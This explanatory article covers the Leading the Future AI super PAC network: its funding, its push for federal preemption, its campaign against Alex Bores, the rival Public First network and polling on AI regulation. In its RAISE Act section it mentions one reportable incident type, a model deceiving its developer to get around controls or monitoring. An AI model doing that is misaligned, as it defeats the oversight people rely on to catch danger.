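# Criticism of the Leading the Future super PAC network and public opinion on AI regulation

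## What Leading the Future is and what it asks for

Leading the Future is a network of American political groups that technology investors and executives launched in August 2025. It spends money on elections and advertising to win a single national law on artificial intelligence in place of AI laws that differ from state to state. It was the largest AI-focused political network active in the 2026 midterm elections. Critics accuse it of using industry money to block safeguards, meaning legal duties on AI developers such as safety testing, disclosure and incident reporting. A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards and also has AI company funding.

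### The committees and the nonprofit

The network centres on a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give them money directly or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC*, 2025). Such committees multiplied after *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed corporations to spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates. A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so anyone can look up who gave and how much.

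An advocacy nonprofit works under looser rules. It can run issue ads, which argue about a subject without asking viewers to vote for anyone, as Reuters noted in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). It also does not have to publish the names of its donors, and opponents call this dark money. If a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names the nonprofit, and the public usually cannot trace the money any further.

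Two political consultants, one from each party, lead the network. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm. They planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*.

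The parent committee has two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic contests and American Mission for Republican ones, so the network can work inside both parties' primaries. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported from the filings that the parent sent each affiliate $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, along with $3 million to a Florida committee for state politics. It sent each affiliate another $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The affiliates also share people with the parent, including Vlasto, who is Think Big's treasurer. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a campaign finance watchdog, names him in that role in a May 2026 complaint against Think Big and American Mission, which alleges that the two super PACs unlawfully concealed who was really receiving their payments.

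Build American AI is the network's advocacy nonprofit. It runs issue ads for the industry's legislative agenda, and its organisers planned to spend an eight-figure sum on them by the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. In November 2025 the network opened a $10 million campaign to press Congress for a national policy that would override state laws, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, told CNBC that there was "broad public demand" for such a policy.

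### Who pays, and how much

The network announces fundraising totals to the press, while its super PACs report to the FEC what they have actually received. News accounts often mix these figures. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) used the groups' own totals to put the combined funds of Leading the Future and Public First at more than $200 million. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report from June 2026, gave a much smaller number for Leading the Future, based on a tally of federal filings by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money.

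| Date | Leading the Future's money | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million at launch | Announcement | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| End of 2025 | $125 million raised | Announcement | CNBC |
| April 2026 | Over $140 million raised, affiliates included | Announcement | Axios |
| First quarter of 2026 | $25 million raised by the parent committee, about $51 million on hand | FEC filing | Axios |
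| June 2026 | Over $75 million raised, $23.5 million spent | Tally of FEC filings | Michigan Public |
| End of June 2026 | $31.5 million on hand | FEC filing | Axios |

The June tally is little more than half of what the network had announced in April. Of that tally, $25 million arrived in the first quarter, which leaves at most about $50 million for 2025, compared with the $125 million the network announced for that year. Donations to Build American AI would explain part of the difference, since they do not appear in the super PACs' filings, and pledges that donors had not yet paid may explain more. Public records are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

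The filings also suggest that the parent PAC raised little money in the spring. Its balance fell by about $20 million between March and June, the amount it transferred to Think Big and American Mission, so new donations can have covered little more than its other costs.

Most of the known money comes from a few people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to filings that Fortune reviewed and Stan (2026) cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The two men and their firm gave all the money the parent committee raised in the first quarter of 2026. Stan also counts Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna among the biggest donors. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, so the largest donors share a financial interest in that company. Other backers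 since the launch are Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor CNBC reports how much they gave.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leading figures gave over $180 million ahead of the midterms. That total includes money from Anthropic, which funds the other side, so it overstates how much Leading the Future had available.

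### A national framework in place of state laws

Vlasto told CNBC in July 2026 that the network wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI." The network calls the alternative, AI laws that differ from state to state, a patchwork. When it launched, he and Moffatt described their opponents as a "vast force" that wanted to slow the deployment of AI and "erect a patchwork of regulation." The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, along with the politicians who support them. Its agenda covered both the federal and state levels, according to the launch announcement, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025).

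Congress can replace state laws through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It has this power because the US Constitution ranks federal law above state law. A federal law can set a floor, which leaves states free to demand more of AI developers, or a ceiling, which no state may exceed. Congress could also forbid state rules while putting hardly anything in their place, which Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, calls "preempting with nothing."

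Congress came close to that in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium, but the Senate removed it after objections from both parties.

The network's leaders are definite about who should regulate AI but vaguer about what the national rules should require of developers. In April 2026 they said they would back candidates committed to a framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities," which could describe a strict law or a weak one. Vlasto denies that the network opposes state laws as such and points to its support for the final version of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. However, the network spent heavily against a legislator who had pushed for a stricter version. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of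 the industry, describes American Mission in her Citation Needed tracker as working for federal rules that would override "stronger state-level protections."

As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI rules, despite several proposals. In November 2025, Republicans tried again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft that would override state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

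A Senate draft in September 2026 went further on both counts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would override state AI laws but also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

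The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which changes who will write any such law. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, had told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do." Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive the change in control but thinks it could lead to a federal standard.

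### The Fairshake model

The network's method comes from the cryptocurrency industry. In the 2024 elections, a super PAC named Fairshake used a very large fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation the industry disliked, and gave generously to allies and possible allies in both parties, as Sledge (2026) recounts in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. CNBC puts Fairshake's spending at $200 million. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto sceptic. Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, and made progress on a wider bill that the large crypto companies wanted.

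It is hard to say how much of this Fairshake's money caused. Porter lost to Adam Schiff, a well-known congressman, and Brown ran in a state that Trump carried easily. Still, the people behind Leading the Future saw it firsthand. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto has also served as Fairshake's spokesman.

The strategy does not depend on the outcome of any one race. White told NPR that a single junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was "sending a message to other candidates" who might be thinking of taking a position. If so, the network has a reason to announce big totals early, because politicians deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill must consider what might be spent against them, and pledged money can deter them almost as well as money already in the bank.

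### The Public First network

Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Carson heads the group, an advocacy nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

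Public First Action opposes federal preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards," according to Anthropic (2026), the AI company that became its first publicly known donor. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. Both networks therefore accept a national law that overrides state laws, but they disagree about how strictly that law must regulate AI companies.

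Public First Action's totals are also self-reported. At the end of June 2026, it said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). As a nonprofit, it doesn't have to name its donors and has chosen not to, but Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

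The super PACs' filings show that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It passed almost all of this to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy, which received nearly $10 million more from Public First Action. So about three-quarters of what the two groups gave Jobs and Democracy came from Public First Action, a nonprofit whose donors the public cannot see. Leading the Future's parent committee, by contrast, names its donors.

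Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million on July 21, for a total of $40 million. Anthropic (2026) stated in July that both gifts were solely for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate." The February announcement described the same purposes but did not mention a bar on election spending. Amodei separately gave $1 million to a super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns.

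The restriction applies only to Anthropic's own money. Public First Action can still use other donors' money to back candidates, and it can spend more of it that way if Anthropic is paying for the educational work.

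## The charge that industry money blocks safeguards, and the replies on jobs and China

Critics say that Leading the Future exists to protect AI companies from regulation. They argue that its donors gain from light rules, that it attacks lawmakers who write safeguards, that its advertisements often avoid AI so that voters cannot judge the real issue, and that its payments are hard to trace. Some of these claims are much better supported than others, and some also apply to Public First. The network's main reply is that a patchwork of state laws slows American developers, which reduces jobs and helps China.

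### Donors with money at stake

Alex Bores is a New York State Assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he compared the network's spending to a venture capital investment, because its backers' "returns could be trillions." Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI super PACs are "expecting a return on that investment." The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group with an online library of the ads called *AI Super PACs* (2026), accuses technology executives of enriching themselves at the expense of jobs and children's safety.

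The donors clearly have a stake, because nearly all the parent committee's disclosed money came from investors in OpenAI and from the Brockmans. The other known gifts are far smaller. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) lists $100,000 from Perplexity and $250,000 to American Mission from a company that Joe Lonsdale appears to control.

A stake in AI doesn't prove that someone wants weak rules. An investor in OpenAI might prefer one strict law to a dozen milder ones that conflict, or might want strict rules because a serious accident could damage the whole industry. The policies the network asks for are better evidence of its aims. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, has opposed state-level rules and urged Congress to adopt the White House framework of March 2026. That framework calls for "a minimally burdensome national standard,"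 so the network probably isn't seeking strict regulation.

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that tracks the network's spending, makes a stronger accusation. Its AI policy adviser, Colin McGlynn, says AI executives are "doling out millions to kill any safeguards" against harmful chatbots. This goes too far, because the network says it supports rules to protect children and privacy, and it backed the final RAISE Act. Critics do have a good case that the network wants light rules.

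### The RAISE Act and the campaign against Bores

The network spent millions of dollars against Bores, who lost his Democratic primary in June 2026. Yet it supports the law he is best known for, because that law changed so much.

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing it with a near copy of SB 53, a weaker California law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After negotiations, she signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version in March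 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

Both versions cover frontier models, the most powerful AI models, which they define by the computing power used to train them. The comparison below draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a summary of the earlier bill by the law firm Willkie (2025), City & State's account, the New York State Senate's text of the earlier bill, and the final text in the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

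| | Bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 | Law after Hochul's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | All frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
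| Dangerous models | A ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | No ban; large developers publish how they assess and reduce the risk |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including when a company believes a threat is imminent | Within 72 hours, mainly for incidents that have already caused harm |
| Public report on each new model | None | Before or at release |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

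Hochul's changes weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. The final law lowers the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe and adds a requirement for a public report on each new model. Legislators also kept the 72-hour deadline, although Hochul had proposed California's 15 days.

The reporting duty became weaker because it covers fewer incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident a company must report involve death, injury or other harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

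The loss of the ban may matter more than the large cut in penalties. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the original $30 million maximum would have been 6 percent of that revenue, and the new maximum is 0.6 percent. Much larger companies would hardly notice either. The ban would have made it illegal to release a sufficiently dangerous model. The final law instead requires a large developer to explain how it handles the danger and then follow its own plan.

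The network can therefore support the final law and oppose Bores without contradicting itself. The law closely follows California's, so it adds little to the patchwork, and it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. Bores wanted to restrict releases, and he planned to seek more rules on AI development, chatbots and data centres in Congress. CNBC reported that the network opposed him largely because he had pushed for the more aggressive bill. Think Big called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated."

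This also supports a narrower version of the critics' charge. The network accepted disclosure-based safeguards but spent heavily against a politician who wanted to restrict what companies could release.

It is harder to show that the network's money weakened the RAISE Act itself. Gounardes said in his announcement of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), that the bill had passed despite millions in lobbying by large technology firms. City & State reported that AI developers had also won significant changes to the California law that Hochul used as her model. But lobbying a governor is different from buying ads in a congressional primary, and City & State's account of the negotiations does not mention Leading the Future.

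Bores is also an unusual case. In July 2026, CNBC listed 28 candidates the network had backed and named only Bores as one it had opposed. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that AI super PACs mostly support people who already agree with them. One beneficiary, the New York Democrat Ritchie Torres, has introduced his own AI regulation bill, which critics consider too friendly to the industry.

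But one expensive attack may be enough to worry other politicians. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, who studies money in politics, told the Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry." Public First's Brad Carson told NOTUS he wanted to reassure candidates that no "Death Star" would destroy them for engaging with AI policy. Few lawmakers would admit to dropping or softening a bill out of fear, so it is difficult to establish whether any have.

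### Advertisements about other subjects

Two American Mission ads for Republican candidates did not explicitly mention AI. One, in Texas, promoted House candidate Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior." Its only reference to technology was his support for investment in Texas to "defeat China." American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it, according to the Texas Tribune. The other ad promised that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation," back law enforcement and make life more affordable.

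Think Big used immigration against Bores, who once worked for Palantir. In one digital ad, a narrator says, "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE," the federal immigration enforcement agency. The ad does not explain the dispute over AI law that had made Bores a target. NBC News noted that Bores says he left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and that Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, has supported the network running the ad.

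Common Dreams quotes Ryan Cooper, a journalist at *The American Prospect*, calling such ads "pretextual." Molly White writes in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that most voters don't know how much AI and cryptocurrency companies are spending on elections. The committee names "American Mission" and "Think Big" don't help, since neither suggests AI.

The network has sometimes addressed AI directly. In late 2025 it released an ad attacking Bores for supporting AI regulation, and Build American AI's issue ads argue openly for a national policy. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, says the debate over AI is still at an early stage and will develop over future elections, according to Political Bytes (2026). That may explain why consultants choose other subjects, but voters still don't get the missing information.

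ArcaMax carried a June 2026 report that Public First's affiliates, like Leading the Future's, had largely shied away from ads mentioning AI. In the Bores race, Public First's affiliate Jobs and Democracy answered Think Big with an ad saying that "right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat." Because both networks avoid the subject, it is less likely that Leading the Future does so only because its position is unpopular. Carson believes that most of the public is on Public First's side, but his group still finds other subjects more useful. Both sets of consultants may think that immigration or the cost of living sways more voters.

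### Payments through two new companies

Campaign Legal Center's May 2026 complaint concerns where the super PACs sent their money. Think Big reported that 96.8 percent of its spending went to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission reported that 94.4 percent went to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and used addresses at mail centres in Nevada. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either. Summit Ridge's only other known political client was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funds.

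American Mission reported buying an unusual range of services from Summit Ridge, including television and digital ads, text messages, consulting and website work. Campaign Legal Center argues that a new company with no public presence could hardly have done all this itself and must have passed the money to established firms. Federal law requires committees to report whom they pay. The group argues that paying through a shell company does not remove that duty, so the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work.

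The complaint covered about $10.5 million. By late October, the total had passed $30 million, according to Sledge's analysis of the filings. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes that analysis, reports that American Mission paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big paid Lantern $21.3 million.

In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Campaign Legal Center speculates that the firms' motive may be to avoid a public link to opponents of AI regulation. They may also fear losing clients, because politicians press consultants to work for only one party and this network works for both. The article describes similar complaints, unrelated to AI, against a super PAC and a Texas candidate, so the practice is not limited to the AI industry.

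Leading the Future told the magazine *Wired* in a statement that its tactics are legal. The FEC had not ruled by late October, when it lacked the quorum it needs to act on complaints. The payments are hard to trace, but whether they broke the law is unresolved. Even a ruling against the super PACs would be little evidence of whether their policies are good or bad, because the complaint is about hidden contractors.

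### The argument from patchwork to China

The network first points to the cost of complying with different state laws. It then argues that if development slowed, the United States would lose jobs and let China catch up or take the lead. Vlasto told CNBC that a national framework is urgent because "it is still the early innings of the technology" and people are adopting it quickly. Hunt told NOTUS that the network would back leaders who support a "clear, consistent national framework" that helps America "win the race against China." In these remarks, neither gave a figure for the delay that state laws cause.

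New York's and California's AI laws now have much in common, but a company operating in both states still faces different rules. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York allows 72 hours. New York requires large developers to file a statement disclosing their ownership, and California protects employees who report wrongdoing. These differences mean extra legal work, but a large developer could comply with both laws by following the stricter rule on each point. New York's law also lets state regulators accept incident reporting under an equivalent federal standard.

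The patchwork argument is stronger against the bill that Bores wanted. Its ban might have stopped a company from releasing a model in New York that it could release in California. Other states have introduced AI bills too, and conflicts could multiply if each state chose its own definitions. So the network's worry about where state regulation could lead is reasonable, even though the two laws enacted so far give it only modest support. Defenders of state laws reply that waiting for Congress could mean having no rules. The Texas Tribune noted that hundreds of AI bills had stalled in Congress.

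The link to jobs is less direct. Build American AI's Nathan Leamer thinks the industry's message will work better if it emphasises how AI can revive American manufacturing, according to a *Politico* report that Campaign Legal Center cites. That is advice about persuasion, and to support the claim itself, the network would need to show that state safeguards reduce investment or hiring, and that faster AI development creates more jobs than it removes. The second is hard to show because AI companies also say their systems will automate work. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, lists this among the reasons for public hostility to the industry.

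Some candidates the network supports make a jobs argument that has little to do with safety laws. Jace Yarbrough, a Texas Republican whom American Mission helped, wants to make it easier for fossil fuel companies to get permits, which he argues would create jobs and power AI. If energy is the main limit on growth, relaxing incident reporting rules would do little to ease that limit.

Lonsdale, a supporter of the network, described Bores as a "random legislator in New York state" who wanted to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China." Build American AI also paid TikTok and Instagram influencers $5,000 a video to promote scripted messages presenting Chinese AI as a threat, according to a May 2026 *Wired* investigation described on doc.surf, a copy of Wikipedia.

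A single national law would end the patchwork of state laws, but it could be as strict as the bill Bores wanted, or stricter, and so still slow some releases. If the network cares most about moving faster than China, then it objects to strict rules at any level of government, and its complaint about a patchwork obscures that. Bores argues that regulation doesn't have to slow innovation.

China's progress also depends on its supply of advanced chips, which state safety laws do not control. Public First's affiliates supported Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat, and Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, who both favour export controls on semiconductors. In late 2025, however, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China, which NOTUS counted as a major win for the AI industry. Slower American releases could still help Chinese companies, but a serious estimate would have to compare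 that effect with the effect of chip sales.

One of Hochul's changes, replacing a test based on computing costs with one based on revenue, conflicts with the network's argument. City & State reported that the original test would have covered companies in countries such as China, where companies generally have lower revenue. Under the revenue test, some of those companies avoid the heaviest duties while the largest American developers must comply.

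### Public First's industry money

Leading the Future's defenders can fairly ask why Anthropic's money should be less suspect than that of OpenAI executives. White told WYSU (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Anthropic could gain from the rules it supports. New York's legislature noted in the RAISE Act that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so requiring them would cost those companies relatively little. A newer competitor might pay more, although the $500 million revenue threshold protects small companies from the heaviest duties.

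Anthropic answered that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy, and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing stronger regulation. The safeguards Public First wants would also bind Anthropic, which is a better defence than the restriction on its gifts. But a company can still profit from regulation that binds it if customers trust it more or its rivals find compliance harder.

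Some of the other accusations against Leading the Future also apply to Public First. Its affiliates run ads that avoid the subject of AI, and most of its nonprofit's donors are secret. But Campaign Legal Center's complaint about shell companies names only the two Leading the Future affiliates.

The networks' policy positions can also overlap. Defending Our Values, Public First's Republican affiliate, spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer in Texas. Mealer wants uniform national regulation with safeguards and has promised to help turn Trump's AI framework into law, the same framework that Build American AI urged Congress to adopt.

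Like Public First, the separate super PAC Guardrails Alliance campaigns for tougher rules. It commissioned a poll on how voters see candidates who accept support from AI super PACs.

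## What polls show about AI regulation and what they leave open

Critics of Leading the Future often say that it works against what most Americans want on AI regulation. To show this, they have to find a majority for a particular policy and then show that the network opposes that policy. Polls can show only whether the majority exists, and many measure opinion on regulation in general, which the network says it supports too.

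The claim also combines four questions: whether people want more regulation, whether they would accept slower AI progress in exchange, whether they want the states or the federal government to write the rules, and whether the issue affects how they vote. Critics have strong evidence that the public wants more rules and good evidence that it would accept some delay. Answers about state and federal power vary widely with the wording, and AI still ranks well below the cost of living among the issues people want politicians to address.

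### Whether people want more regulation

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 2,980 Americans from a nationally representative panel. Seventy-six percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). Even among daily AI users, 73 percent said so.

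Other pollsters found smaller majorities. In October, 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Support had risen six points since Navigator's December 2025 poll, which surveyed 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in online panel (*Views of AI and data centers*). In June and July, 68 percent of 1,320 adults said the government had done too little, 22 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

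The polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults in September about the pace of AI instead. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent thought it was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace. This is weaker evidence about regulation, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still doubt that the government would regulate it well.

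| Survey in 2026 | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC, October (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin) | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| AP-NORC, September (Labow) | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |

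In every row of the table, a smaller share of Republicans than Democrats gave the listed answer, but a majority of Republicans still gave it. Annenberg and AP-NORC use probability-based panels, which recruit people at random instead of taking volunteers. Their results are close to Navigator's, so Navigator's opt-in panel probably isn't the reason it found a majority.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports support for specific rules, which the findings above do not cover. Verasight, a polling firm that paid for the survey itself, asked 1,690 adults in June. It found that 89 percent supported making companies disclose their safety test results, and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk.

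Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act, which relies on disclosure, so the network and the public largely agree on disclosure. But it spent heavily against Alex Bores, whose original bill would have banned the release of dangerous models. The 80 percent figure is therefore better evidence of a gap between the network and the public than the general questions are, although Verasight asked about a federal power and Bores had proposed a state ban. The question also mentioned no drawbacks, and people tend to approve of safety measures that seem to have none.

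### Whether they would accept slower progress

In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Gallup, 2025), Vigers and Lall reported that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for maintaining rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents. The word "maintain" may have raised support, since it suggests that the rules already exist. Gallup also did not ask which rules people had in mind.

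The network argues that a slowdown in AI development would benefit China. Swartz (2026) reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. Republicans were more divided, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that, in a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

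The result is closer when the question raises the possible downsides of regulation and people can say they are unsure. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked in March whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 percent and strict rules for 33 percent, while 23 percent were not sure. In Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026), Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk, by 48 to 42 percent, the reverse of the usual party difference. An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project also found that support for restrictions was weaker when people considered the prospect of Chinese leadership, though still only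 a minority favored rapid development.

People who choose rules over speed still care about the race. In June 2026, 43 percent of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. Republicans (54 percent) were much more likely than Democrats (34 percent) to call it extremely or very important. Gallup found that 79 percent want America to have the more advanced technology, which is close to the 77 percent in Pew's survey who considered U.S. leadership at least somewhat important.

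Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans think China is already more advanced in AI, and only 12 percent think the United States is. Many respondents who are asked about giving up America's lead therefore don't believe it has one. These polls also don't show how much delay people would tolerate. A voter could accept a safety test that delays a model by a month but reject a rule that gives China a lasting advantage, though both count as "slower".

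### Whether states or Washington should write the rules

Support for more AI regulation can be compatible with Leading the Future's position. The network says it wants national rules, and a voter who wants strict rules may also want Congress to write them for the whole country. The two would disagree if the federal law were weaker than the voter wants, or if it canceled state laws before anything replaced them. To find this out, pollsters asking about preemption would have to describe the federal law, and few do.

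The best neutral evidence supports the network's case for federal regulation. When Annenberg asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52 percent chose the federal government and 15 percent chose the states. Support for federal leadership was higher among Democrats (57 percent) than Republicans (47 percent). But a third of respondents were not sure, and the federal government can take the lead without stopping states from going further.

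A poll by TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, produced a much higher figure. TechNet and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025, the same month that Nathan Leamer of Build American AI spoke of broad public demand for a national policy. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) made respondents choose between a single national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies," with no option for being unsure. Seventy-one percent chose the national policy.

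By then respondents had answered questions about China winning the AI race and about a national standard keeping America competitive. TechNet next gave them a series of statements, nearly all on one side, such as that large states like California or Texas should not control AI development for everyone else. When it repeated the original question, support for a national policy rose only slightly, to 75 percent, perhaps because the questions about China and competitiveness had already raised it.

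TechNet's summaries go beyond its data. In *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025), TechNet announced that Americans overwhelmingly preferred Congress to individual states. Respondents had been asked to choose between Congress, the president and "someone else", with no mention of the states, and 49 percent chose Congress. TechNet also wrote that 68 percent thought state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. It had asked about *national security* standards, and it is much easier to agree that state and local authorities should not set those.

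Opponents of preemption have also published polls. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls preemption the weakest proposal it tested, because only 16 percent of 1,007 likely voters would bar states from regulating AI. A YouGov poll commissioned by the conservative Institute for Family Studies found 57 percent opposed to adding preemption to the annual defence bill, as reported in *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported majorities against the sponsors of the three-year preemption draft in both their home districts.

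| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether federal or state government should take the lead | 52% federal, 15% state, 33% not sure |
| TechNet | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |
| AI Policy Institute | Barring state rules, allowing them until Congress acts, or letting states set their own | 16% bar, 50% until Congress acts, 20% states set their own, 14% not sure |
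| Institute for Family Studies | Blocking state AI rules through the defence bill | 19% support, 57% oppose |
| Tech Oversight Project | The local representative's efforts to "weaken" state laws on catastrophic risk | 56% oppose in Jay Obernolte's district, 63% in Lori Trahan's |

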